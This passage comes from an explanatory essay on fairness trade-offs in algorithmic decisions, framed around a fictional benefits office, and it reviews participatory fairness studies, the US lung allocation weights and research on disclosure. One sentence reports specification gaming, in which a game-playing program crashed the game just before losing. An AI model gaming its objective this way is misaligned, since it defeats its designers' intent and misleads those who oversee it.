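| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | 0 |
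| Outcome test | Equal precision | 0 |

The last column adds up to 20 because two participants ranked more than one criterion first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is among the criteria specialists use most and the American 80% rule of thumb is a version of it. Several participants wanted the model to judge people on their own circumstances. One of them objected to conditional statistical parity because age affects a person's employment and credit history, so comparing only people with the same history can hide a disadvantage that comes from age.

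The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team would have disagreements to negotiate. One person did not turn up. Each team began by reviewing the definitions together.

In the negotiation, the teams had to reach a unanimous decision without the researchers taking part. The first team voted to narrow the list, then split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complained. Everybody in the second team explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. They then tried voting but would accept only a unanimous result, and finally combined conditional statistical parity with both criteria about individuals. The third team held a debate, led largely by two members,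 and ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams agreed by including nearly everybody's favourite criterion. This was fairly easy because the tool showed how one model performed on each criterion but not the trade-offs of meeting it, so no team had to say which applicants should lose a loan.

Counterfactual fairness also has a weakness that participants may not have noticed. The tool changed one characteristic and kept the rest of the record the same, so a model always passes the test for sex if the developer has deleted that column, even if the model can infer sex from other columns. Someone should explain this to participants before they choose.

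### A different criterion for each characteristic

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment on the same German data, in which participants could choose a separate fairness criterion for each characteristic in an applicant's record. Each person first picked the characteristics they thought mattered for fairness and ranked them. They then chose or invented a criterion for each one and set the largest gap they would accept. At the end they could change their ranking. The session took nearly two hours.

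The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of 26, who paired a characteristic with a fairness criterion 128 times in total. Participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, custom criteria 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times, conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each, and equalised odds 10 times. None chose demographic parity. Only six people used the same approach for every characteristic. Most custom criteria combined existing ones, such as counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity for sex.

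Participants looked well beyond legally protected characteristics. On average they selected six characteristics, and 15 of the 26 participants included whether the applicant had a registered telephone. One called using this information "nonsense". Consulting even a small group can reveal concerns like this one, which a developer who checks only age and sex would miss.

They would accept only small gaps. For equalised odds between foreign workers and others, the average limit was 3.2%, compared with the 20% that the American rule of thumb allows. People setting such limits need to know how large a gap chance alone can produce. The test data covered 200 applicants, and in a group of 40, one more approval raises the selection rate by 2.5 percentage points.

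The researchers were studying how people compare results across groups, so it made sense to leave out four people because those four thought a fair model should lend according to ability to repay. An office that consults the public can't set such people aside, since their answer is also a view about what the model should do.

### Criteria that people write themselves

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues first asked eighteen participants to say in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them the eight existing criteria as examples of how to make an idea measurable. With a researcher's help, participants turned their ideas into exact rules, decided how large a gap to tolerate and saw how the credit model performed. Together, they wrote 47 criteria.

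| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing criterion | 15 | Equal true positive rates for unskilled workers and people in other jobs |
| A combination of existing criteria | 8 | For sex, both counterfactual fairness and equal selection rates |
| A new criterion about results | 6 | Among people with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers and others are equally likely to get a good rating |
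| A rule about how the model works | 18 | Credit history counts most, and sex and age count for nothing |

The largest group, with 18 criteria, was about how the model reaches its results, which none of the usual fairness measures covers. Ten of these criteria required the developer to leave out certain characteristics altogether. Like counterfactual fairness, this may not achieve what the participant wants. The developer should explain why, then ask what the exclusion was meant to prevent. Participants who combined criteria always required all of them to hold at once, so the developer would have to show them which models, if any, meet them all.

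Thirteen of the 18 participants identified possible biases by imagining themselves in someone else's position, which non-claimants did badly in the benefit surveys. Five drew on their own disadvantages, one of whom blamed an earlier rejection on being an immigrant. Twelve of the 18 had already had a loan approved, and people whom banks keep refusing might have written different rules.

### Questions for the benefits office

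The office could avoid much of this difficulty by asking about consequences before naming any criterion. For example, it could ask whether claimants would rather it investigate 160 of every 1,000 honest people in group A and 20 of every 1,000 in group B, or investigate 109 of every 1,000 in each group but find 46 fewer overpayments. Claimants can answer this without learning any statistics.

Claimants can say what an investigation would do to their household, which of these results they could accept if they did not know which group they were in, and which they would reject no matter how much money was saved. Caseworkers can say how often a recorded overpayment turned out to be the office's mistake. Both should be able to add options to the list.

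Wording can influence the answers. If the office investigates 160 people in one group of 1,000 and 20 in another, the same result can be described as leaving 840 and 980 people alone. The first two numbers differ by a factor of eight, while the second two look nearly equal. The office should show participants both versions, or give each version to half of them and see whether the answers differ.

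People may also change their minds as they learn. In the experiment with 128 pairs, ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities at the end, but most of the changes were small. Nine people reordered their lists, and eight of those moved a single characteristic. Some had thought harder about what was relevant to a loan. The director can distinguish a considered answer from one that depends on how the question was worded by asking before and after the discussion and recording the reason for any change.

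### Ways to settle the disagreement

Negotiation often produces options that nobody had at the start. The first EARN team, for example, proposed a second look after a complaint, which is an appeal procedure and wasn't on the list of criteria. But confident speakers can dominate. A unanimity rule lets one person block everything, and it also favours agreements that are vague about who loses.

Voting always produces a result, but the result can depend on how the organisers count the votes. In the EARN study, counterfactual fairness got six first-choice votes to consistency's five. When Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency led by 23 points to 21. Conditional statistical parity won under both methods.

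A bigger danger is that a majority outvotes the people most exposed to errors. The constructed office has 500 honest claimants in group A and 800 in group B. If they all voted for the rule least likely to get them investigated, group B would win and the office would investigate the claimants with the highest scores first. Of the four rules, that one is the harshest on honest people in group A. To guard against this, the office can report each group's vote separately and set a limit before the vote, such as a maximum ratio between the two groups' false positive rates.

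Averaging people's stated weights can select an option that nobody prefers. Suppose ten panel members say how much worse a wrongful investigation is for someone in group A than for someone in group B. Six say it is equally bad, and four say it is ten times as bad. Under the assumptions used earlier for the four rules, the six should prefer investigating the highest scores first, and the four should prefer equal selection rates. The mean of their answers is 4.6, which would select equal true positive rates. The median is 1, which would select investigating the highest scores first. A compromise may be the right outcome, but the panel should choose it knowingly.

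Another approach is to let the accountable body decide and make it give reasons. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea, which they called accountability for reasonableness, for health insurers and health services that have to refuse some treatments. They expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about principles, so they set four conditions for the process:

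- The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the problem.
- People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Somebody makes sure that the body meets these conditions.

In the benefits office, even someone in group B would see "group A has fewer savings, so a delay in rent payments harms its members more" as a relevant reason, but not "this rule makes our department look efficient." The conditions suit an office where one director is responsible for the choice, because they don't require a consensus that may never come. But they still let her find a respectable reason for what she already wanted, so she should have to answer the strongest objection from each group as well as explain her own view.

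In *SAF*, Curto and Comim (2023) hope for more agreement than Daniels and Sabin did. Their Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness covers a whole project. Before development starts, the team identifies everyone the system will affect, and their representatives agree on fairness objectives or conclude that the system isn't needed. The team then documents users' needs, invites representatives to design sessions, works on bias in the data and the model, and tests prototypes with users. At launch, the team publishes measures of whether the system meets the objectives. It repeats the process whenever it revises the system.

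An agreement reached early can still influence the target and the labels, which a vote on finished models can't. But Curto and Comim had not tested their process in practice when they published it. The process aims for agreements that everybody can accept, so an office would still need a rule for when participants can't reach one. Curto and Comim also want the result to satisfy at least demographic parity. That decides in advance one of the main questions the participants are supposed to discuss, and it favours a criterion that no participant in the EARN study ranked first.

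### Public weights in the American lung allocation rule

In American transplant policy, weights from a public exercise became part of a rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks the candidates for each donated lung. Its old rule sorted them first by distance from the donor, so a candidate 249 nautical miles away with the donor's blood type came before a much sicker one 251 nautical miles away whose blood type was only compatible. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) calculated the weights implied by the old rule's rankings. For lungs from adult donors, closeness to the donor carried 81% of the weight.

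In 2020 OPTN invited the public to help set new weights. Participants compared six attributes in pairs: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biological traits that make a match harder to find, being a child, having donated an organ, and the efficiency of getting the lung to the patient. The analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights. If someone considers survival twice as important as urgency, and urgency twice as important as efficiency, the weights for those three are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%.

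According to Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, 196 people responded. OPTN's lung committee did the same exercise.

| | Old rule | Committee's first answers | Public's answers | Rule from March 2023 | Rule from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on closeness or efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Weight on being a child | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
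| Urgency compared with survival | 67 to 33 | 75 to 25 | About equal | Equal | Equal |

Before choosing the rule's weights, the committee had analysts simulate four sets, two of them close to the public's answers, and then six more. Staff asked members to read the public's comments and sometimes to argue for the view they opposed. In the end the committee gave urgency and survival equal weight, as the public had, although its own members had first put three times as much weight on urgency. Consultation also changed how the rule measured survival, from one year to five, because some commenters thought one year was too short.

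The new rule seems to have worked better than the old one. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant*, a study of some of the sickest lung patients, cites research showing that the new score has reduced waiting times and deaths on the waiting list. All six sets of weights in the second round of simulations reduced deaths, so this isn't evidence that the public chose the best set. Much of the benefit probably came from dropping the rigid distance boundary.

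In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order, which coincided with the new rule. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the board responded in November with an emergency change to simplify logistics, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and reducing the other weights proportionally. The board's monitoring plan gives 7 May 2026 as the start date. The public could comment only after the decision, but the change expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

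Staff of the organisations that recover donated organs had wanted more weight on efficiency from the start. OPTN (2020) reported in the summary of its October meeting that they had ranked it higher than most other participants did. They made up only 9% of the participants, so their view had little effect on the average. The later rise in out-of-order transplants doesn't prove them right, since it may have other causes. But they placed the organs, and when domain experts disagree with everybody else about their daily work, the committee should find out why before it averages their answers with the rest.

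### Small panels, weak powers and the right to refuse

The lung exercise also shows how unrepresentative a consultation can be. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%. Of the 57 patients, about ten (17%) were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. The credit experiments recruited through universities and social media, and the average age in the EARN study was 28.

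OPTN staff answered that informed participation matters more than a very large sample. That is true for finding objections and overlooked options, because one well-informed person can point out that the telephone column is unfair. The argument is weaker when the organisers turn answers into percentages, which ten more patients from the waiting list could have shifted. A benefits office could use a small panel to find out what matters and why, and a larger random sample of claimants to learn how many agree. Either way, it should pay people for their time and publish who took part.

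Critics also object that organisations consult people without giving them any power. Curto and Comim discuss this as participation washing, in which a company uses a participatory process to cover for decisions that serve only itself. They consider participation effective only if the system meets the agreed objectives and the participants themselves judge the process a success. This test is demanding, but useful if somebody outside the organisation applies it. The claimants' right to force one reconsideration of any choice gives them some power before the system goes live. A later right of appeal does not replace this. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a human, and this had no statistically significant effect on the participants' preferences.

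Another limit of the three credit experiments is that participants could say how to judge a lending model but not whether the bank should have one. Some people would reject a model however well it performed. In the British survey, participants leaned slightly towards human officials even when the AI was just as fast and accurate, with an average of 45.4 on the 100-point scale. An office that offers only a choice of criteria will count people who oppose any model as supporters of whichever criterion they dislike least.

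The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness starts with the question of whether to refuse a model, before the developer has built anything. An office may have reason not to give claimants the final word, since they might refuse any unwelcome check and taxpayers also have a stake in the answer, but it should still ask them. A clear refusal may change little if nobody has to act on it, as Amsterdam's participation council found when it opposed the city's welfare model. The office should therefore announce before the first meeting who will answer a refusal, by what date, and what evidence could persuade the director to drop the model.

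## What stating the trade-offs is meant to achieve, and whether it does

After hearing from caseworkers and claimants, the director of the benefits office chooses a rule. If she keeps the table of options and her reasons private, few claimants will learn that there was a choice. Many philosophers and legal scholars think she should publish both, and they give good reasons why people are owed this information. It is less clear that publishing it improves decisions, and in some experiments a disclosure left the people it was supposed to protect worse off.

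### The argument for disclosure

The case for disclosure can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody can build a model for decisions about people without making value judgements.
2. People who rely on the model, or who live under its decisions, are entitled to know which judgements others have made for them.
3. They can contest a judgement and get it changed only if they know about it.
4. Whoever makes these judgements should therefore state them openly.

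The inventory of choices supports the first premise. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that the learning program itself also contains value-laden design choices, against the objection that values enter only through the data and the use of the results.

The second premise covers both the director, who relies on the developer's model, and the claimants, who are subject to its decisions. If the model contains priorities the director doesn't know about, she may promote them while believing she is carrying out the council's policy. A public body that can stop someone's rent money owes that person an account of how it decides, even if the person can do nothing with the account.

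The third premise is true but limited. Claimants need to know about a judgement to contest it, but they also need somebody who has to answer them, because an office could publish everything without changing what it does.

In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2020), the philosopher Kevin Elliott gives several practical reasons for openness about values. Readers learn that relying on a result may promote values they reject, and they may be able to redo the analysis with their own priorities. Openness can also help them influence the choice of values in the first place, and it supports other measures, such as consulting the people a study affects. Elliott was writing about science, where a reader who dislikes the values behind one study can look for another. A benefits claimant can't choose a different benefits office, so knowing the values behind a rule helps her less than a chance to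 influence it.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make trade-offs easier to inspect than human decisions do. A caseworker may not know whether she would have opened the same case if the claimant had been born elsewhere, but a developer can rerun the model on last year's 2,000 claims with a different threshold and see who would have been investigated. An algorithm also needs an exact objective, so somebody has to write down a priority that an official could leave unstated.

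The economist Diane Coyle describes the hope behind such arguments in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020). One model suggested that if an algorithm made bail decisions, 40% fewer people would be in prison with no more reoffending. The algorithm might also refuse bail to a larger proportion of people from minority groups. A court that can see this conflict can require equal bail rates across groups, and the results may still be better than those of human judges.

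This advantage depends on access. ProPublica, for example, could not examine COMPAS until it obtained the scores. An algorithm that only its owner can test may be harder for outsiders to question than a judge who has to give reasons in open court.

### Uncertainty, motives and effects

"Transparency" can refer to quite different information. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, distinguishes three kinds.

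| Kind of transparency | What it tells people | What the benefits office might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | How uncertain a result is and what evidence supports it | "The 50% score for group B rests on 100 past claims, so the true rate could be between 40% and 60%." |
| Retrospective value transparency | Which values motivated or influenced a past choice | "We chose this threshold to recover as much public money as our staff could manage." |
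| Prospective value transparency | How relying on the system is likely to affect things people care about | "This rule would put 80 honest people in group A and 16 in group B through an investigation each year." |

Most tools for explainable AI, which are meant to show why a model produced a particular result, offer the epistemic kind. Such a tool might show a claimant that her score would have stayed below the cutoff if she had reported her pay rise on time. Nyrup thinks these tools can help but aren't enough on their own. They cover only a few of the possible changes to a record, and people without training may misread them. The claimant learns something about her own score, but not how often the model wrongly flags people like her.

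Disclosure of any kind also has to meet three conditions. The information has to be explicit, meaning that whoever discloses it is aware of it and can put it into words. It also has to be open, so that the right audience can get it, and comprehensible, so that the audience can understand and use it. CarCorp's developers would have failed the explicitness condition, because they never explicitly debated the ethics of changing their target. An office that publishes its error rates only in a technical appendix meets the openness condition but probably fails the comprehensibility one.

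### What a statement of motives misses

Retrospective transparency works best for problem formulation, the step in which a team turns a vague goal into something a model can predict. The values behind choices at this step are usually easy to see. If an employer explains why it chose sales figures to represent a "good employee", and what it gave up, an outsider can see that the model ignores teamwork. Nyrup considers transparency promising at this step even when the designers hadn't thought of their choice as a value judgement.

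Stating motives addresses only part of the problem of inductive risk. A developer can disclose how many false positives the team would accept to avoid one false negative. But the team behind the health-care algorithm that predicted costs could have said truthfully that it used costs because the data were plentiful and tracked medical need. That statement would not have revealed the racial disparity, which researchers found by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness. Once researchers have found such an effect, they can often trace it back to a design choice.

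Even an honest and complete account of a team's motives leaves out the effects nobody foresaw, because people have motives only for effects they have thought about. This omission is more serious with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its formal instructions in a way its designers did not want. One program meant to win a computer game learned to crash the game just before it lost. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers is a similar case.

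Suppose a developer trains a benefits model to predict which investigations end in a finding that stands. In each of two groups, 100 investigations produce 20 findings of real overpayments and 10 mistaken ones. Fluent speakers of the official language get 8 of their 10 mistaken findings overturned on appeal, while other claimants get only 1 overturned. The records then show 22 findings per 100 investigations for the fluent speakers and 29 for the others, so the model learns to rate the second group as about a third riskier. The developer truthfully states that the aim is to find overpayments, but the model has partly learned to find people who don't appeal.

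Prospective transparency, the disclosure of a system's likely effects, could reveal this only if somebody thinks to compare appeals by language. For this reason, Nyrup sees specification gaming as a serious challenge even for this kind of disclosure. The office can reduce the problem by testing the system on cases with independently checked outcomes, publishing what happened to each group after launch, and letting outsiders suggest comparisons. It should also correct its first statement of effects, which is a forecast, as results come in.

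### Compromises that depend on vagueness

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, expect machine learning to force policy-makers to state their objectives more explicitly, and so to expose trade-offs that used to be implicit. Coyle's Brookings article explains why even honest politicians might not welcome this. People often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Legislators who disagree about whether prison should punish or rehabilitate can still vote for the same sentencing guidelines. During the pandemic, a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether saving jobs mattered more than getting its money back. An automated system needs a target, so someone has to return to the disagreement that the compromise had set aside.

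Her main example is the algorithm that awarded British school grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams. Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching the school's results in earlier years, which kept grades from rising overall but penalised the best pupils at schools with weak records. It left out small classes because they provided too little data, so wealthy private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading. After several days of protest, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

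Coyle uses the case to show that preventing grade inflation school by school conflicted with fairness to individuals. The case is also a good argument for disclosure. She notes that the government had not stated its aim publicly beforehand, and that if it had, statisticians might have warned it about the consequences. Leaving the aim vague postponed the dispute, rather than preserving a compromise, until pupils had already lost university places.

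A better reply to the objection is that disclosure doesn't require people to agree on a purpose. Suppose some council members want to recover money and others want to keep families from building up debts they can't repay. Both sides may prefer the rule that equalises true positive rates. The office can publish that rule, its effects and both reasons for supporting it. The compromise survives because the members agreed only on what the office would do. There is little reason to protect a compromise that lasts only while nobody works out who it hurts, at least when the people it hurts had no part in making it.

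Even so, publishing an objective does not settle a conflict. Coyle thinks it is naive to expect disclosure to resolve disputes where people already distrust the police or the welfare authorities, and would first make those institutions trustworthy again. An office with a history of wrongly accusing people might gain more from apologising to them and repaying them than from a clear statement about its next model.

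### Readers who cannot use the information

A disclosure can also shift work onto people who can't do it. Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that openness about values supports trust only when readers can tell how those values affected the result and what a different choice would have produced. Readers can do this for one simple choice, such as whether a survey counts an unwanted kiss as sexual assault, but it is much harder when many choices interact.

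Schroeder's main example is the first major release of the Global Burden of Disease Study, in 1996. One of its most prominent findings was that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. That figure depended heavily on two value judgements. The researchers counted future health losses less than present ones and gave more weight to losses in the middle years of life. Without these weightings, the share falls to 5.6%.

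The researchers acknowledged that both weightings were value judgements and published the alternative calculation, but they did not qualify their headline, and other writers repeated it. Anyone could see in the published volume that the result depended on the weightings, yet Schroeder knew of nobody who had pointed this out before. The study involved more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the results, and a reader without training could hardly work out how they combined.

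A claimant who receives a 60-page technical statement is in a similar position, with less time and more at stake. The office may treat her silence as consent. It should put the main alternative next to the headline figure and explain both in plain words, but most claimants would still lack the means to challenge anything.

Disclosure can help even people who never read it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, cite research on health and safety warnings which found that any benefits came more often from changes by the organisations that had to disclose than from changes by the people warned. A restaurant might clean its kitchen because it has to display a hygiene grade, which also benefits diners who ignore the grade. Similarly, a director who knows that an auditor and a local newspaper will see the false positive rates may choose a different rule.

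Stating the trade-offs works only if somebody can act on the information. Metzen (2024), in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, points out that "transparency" can mean anything from disclosing information to allowing public criticism and sanctions, and that each version can backfire in a different way. For a benefits office, disclosure alone is close to useless. The statement needs to reach readers who have the skill to check it and the right to an answer, such as the external auditor, claimants' representatives and the council.

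### When a warning makes advice worse

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people make better decisions when they know that an adviser gains from misleading them. In the version of the study described in Cain's dissertation, 147 students took part. Some acted as advisers and could examine jars of coins closely. Others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses.

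| What the adviser was paid for | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion | Average gap between the suggestion and the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the biased advisers' suggestions by another $4, so guessers needed to discount them by $4 more to be as well off as before, but they did not discount enough. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'. The researchers found the same pattern when participants estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh.

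The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect people to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice as less unethical when a disclosure came first. Some advisers became more careful after disclosing, but among those who changed their advice, more made it worse than better.

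Another series of experiments found that warning people about an adviser's conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. Participants chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a prize only if the participant picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of participants complied if they did not know about the prize and 81% if the adviser told them. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. Fewer people complied when they learned of the conflict from someone else, decided in private or had time to think.

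Other researchers have found more encouraging results, for example when people could punish bad advisers or see how accurate earlier advice had been. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that these results carry over to ordinary life. The advisers in the experiments knew what range the true answer was in, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. But most biased doctors believe what they tell their patients, and nobody can easily prove them wrong.

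A trade-off statement falls between these two situations. If the office forecasts a false positive rate of 11% for group A and an auditor later measures 20%, the error is plain, as it was in the more encouraging experiments. But no later measurement can refute the director's claim that a wrongful investigation is four times as bad for someone in group A. Licensing is more likely to affect this second kind of statement, because the director can use her openness to excuse a rule she would have been embarrassed to adopt quietly.

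Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but a benefits office has no competitors. The experiments suggest having someone else disclose the conflict of interest. For example, the auditor could report that the director has a savings target or that the developer is paid for each flagged claim. Removing those incentives would be better still. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people deserve accurate information, but warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to eliminate the conflict.

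### Whether stating values costs trust

Supporters often expect openness to increase trust. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reported on a commentary that urged researchers to declare their values and interests partly for this reason. The philosopher Stephen John predicts that openness will sometimes reduce trust. As Moore (2018) explains, John thinks many people misunderstand how science works. When they see ordinary scientific practice, they may reject sound conclusions because they wrongly believe the scientists broke the rules. Similarly, someone who believes a computer can be neutral may be shocked to read that an office chose which group would bear more errors, even though every alternative also involved such a choice.

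*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested the question with 494 Americans. Participants read about a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who studied bisphenol A, a chemical found in plastics. They then saw a slide on which Spence concluded that the chemical either did or did not harm people. On some slides, Spence also stated a value, saying that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority. Participants rated Spence from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty.

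Stating a preference for economic growth lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points compared with stating no value, and stating a preference for public health lowered it by 0.31. The conclusion mattered more, since Spence scored 1.05 points higher for finding the chemical harmful than for finding no harm. Participants may also have suspected bias when the conclusion suited the stated value. Among those who favoured public health, stating that preference lowered the rating by 0.63 points when Spence found harm but by only 0.04 when Spence found none. These subgroups were small, though.

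In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the experiment with 988 people and a better-tested rating scale, and analysed both datasets the same way.

| Effect on the 1-to-7 rating | Original data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a value, compared with stating none | −0.52 (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26) | −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04) |
| Finding no harm, compared with finding harm | −1.1 (−1.3 to −0.82) | −1.0 (−1.1 to −0.84) |

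The penalty for stating a value shrank from about 9% of the scale's range to 2%, which could be chance. The effect of the conclusion barely changed. Hicks and Lobato suggest that during the pandemic people may have got used to scientists talking about public health. Their participants included more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and the chemical was no longer much in the news, so the result may not hold for a bitter political dispute.

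The average effect is small because the two values moved ratings in opposite directions. A scientist who declared a preference for public health was rated roughly 5.3, and one who preferred economic growth roughly 4.6, a difference of 0.65 points before rounding. A scientist who stated no value was rated 5.05. Ratings therefore depended more on which value the scientist declared than on whether they declared one. An office that notices this has a reason to announce that it cares most about honest claimants, whatever its savings target. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it. A trade-off statement always contains bad news for somebody, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it increases trust. People may be right to trust a rule less once they learn that it leads to one group being wrongly investigated eight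 times as often as another.

### The gap in the evidence

There is little direct evidence on the effects of disclosing a model's fairness trade-offs. In the experiments on scientists and advisers, participants learned about a person's values or incentives, which is closest to Nyrup's retrospective kind of transparency. None saw a table of false positive rates for two groups, and none was subject to the resulting decisions. The lending experiments came closer, because participants examined a model's results by group, but those experiments measured which criteria people preferred, not whether publishing the results changed what a lender did.

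These studies therefore support some cautious advice about how to disclose, but they can't show whether an office that discloses will treat people better. A ministry could test this directly. If 40 benefits offices planned to introduce similar models, it could pick 20 at random to publish their options and error rates before launch, while the rest gave the same information only to their auditors. After a year, researchers could compare how many rules had changed, how many honest claimants each office had investigated and how many people had successfully appealed. Surveying claimants' trust would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether the offices treated them better.

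### Experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders

Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, worries that having to disclose can distort what people say and how they make decisions. The argument builds on 2002 lectures by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned that people who know everything they write will become public may massage the truth or produce bland statements that tell readers nothing. Nguyen adds that openness can harm even honest experts, because some good reasons make sense only to people with the right training or experience. An expert who has to justify every decision to outsiders may drop those reasons and act on ones that are easier to explain.

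An experienced caseworker may sense from a phone call that a man has missed a deadline because he is depressed. She might find this harder to defend in a public document than the fact that his form arrived 16 days late. If the office published every caseworker's reasons, she might start to base her decisions on the date. A director choosing a rule could make the same mistake by favouring the number of overpayments found over a judgement about what an investigation does to a family, because the number looks better in a report.

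This is a serious objection to publishing every conversation and individual decision, but it has less force against publishing a model's rules. A caseworker's skill may be impossible to put into words, but a threshold of 25% is already an exact number, so the office loses no expertise by revealing it. Nguyen also accepts that transparency roots out corruption, and that people who depend on experts are vulnerable to the experts' biases. The office can publish the options, their effects and the director's reasons, while caseworkers discuss difficult cases in private and other experienced staff review their work. When caseworkers give advice that they can't fully explain, the office can say so publicly. For example, "Caseworkers expect this rule to miss people with mental illness, but have no figures" gives an auditor something specific to investigate.

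### Public values instead of personal ones

Schroeder's more basic objection to disclosure is that when a scientist clearly explains values that a reader doesn't share, the reader has good reason to trust her less. If people then rely only on scientists who share their values, environmentalists and industrialists will each have their own science, and both will too easily blame every disagreement on values, even when one side has made a mistake.

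Schroeder proposes instead that scientists base their main results on democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives. A citizens' panel, a referendum or an opinion survey could identify these values. Someone would then have to remove any that are politically illegitimate, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on false beliefs. Scientists could still publish a second analysis based on their own values, clearly labelled as such. Readers wouldn't need to study the method behind every result, because competent scientists in the same society would start from roughly the same values.

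The proposal suits a public office well. The director's personal view of how bad a wrongful investigation is should matter no more than anyone else's, and disclosing that view doesn't make it legitimate. The elected council has a better claim to decide, which is a good reason to let it choose the problem and review the criterion.

Relying on democratic values raises a problem for people who lose the vote. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health. If a study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe, Sally should accept that the government may allow its sale, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. An honest claimant in group A has no such option, because the office will apply the majority's rule to her whether she accepts it or not. Schroeder acknowledges that the complaint is most compelling when it comes from people who are repeatedly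 outvoted, often because they belong to a marginalised group. Benefit claimants may well be in that position. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder also asks what scientists should do when they find the public's values morally unacceptable.

Schroeder regards democratic values as compatible with transparency, and people who are outvoted especially need both. Suppose the council chose to investigate the highest scores first. People in group A would need the published figures to learn how much more often the office wrongly investigated them than it did people in group B. Their representatives could then take those figures to a court or to the voters at the next election.

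## Writing the trade-off record

Outvoted claimants can use published error rates only if they can compare them with the rates they would have faced under another rule, so the trade-off record has to cover the options the director rejected as well as the one she chose. A good record lets someone who has never met the director follow her reasoning, find the step they disagree with, and work out which option they would have chosen instead.

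### What goes into the record

| Part | What the office writes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at issue | The choice, and limits on it such as staff numbers | Ask whether the limits could change |
| Options | Everything the office seriously considered, including using no model | Argue for a different option |
| Results by group | Counts and rates for each option, with their uncertainty | Check the figures and see which differences could be chance |
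| Gains and losses | Who does better or worse than under the main alternative | Find their own position |
| Reasons | The facts and, separately, the value judgements | Dispute either one |
| Dissent | Who objected, why, and how the office answered | See whether anyone has raised their objection before |
| Decision-maker | A named person, and the people who gave advice | Know who has to answer |
| Reopening | A date, and results that would force a new decision | Demand a new decision when one of them occurs |

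Facts and value judgements need separate entries because people challenge them in different ways. A survey could show that the director is wrong about claimants' savings, while the council could overrule her value judgements without new data.

The developer should start the record at the same time as the inventory of choices and add to it as the project goes on. A record written after launch will probably read as a defence of the chosen option, because few people will remember the others in detail.

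### A record for the 480 investigations

The record below is for the smaller benefits office, which can investigate 480 of its 2,000 claims. In this version, the director has chosen to move 110 investigations from group A to group B, the option that no fairness criterion describes exactly. The name, the dates and the facts about savings are fictional.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 480 of about 2,000 claims we investigate each year from 1 April 2027. The council's budget sets the number. |
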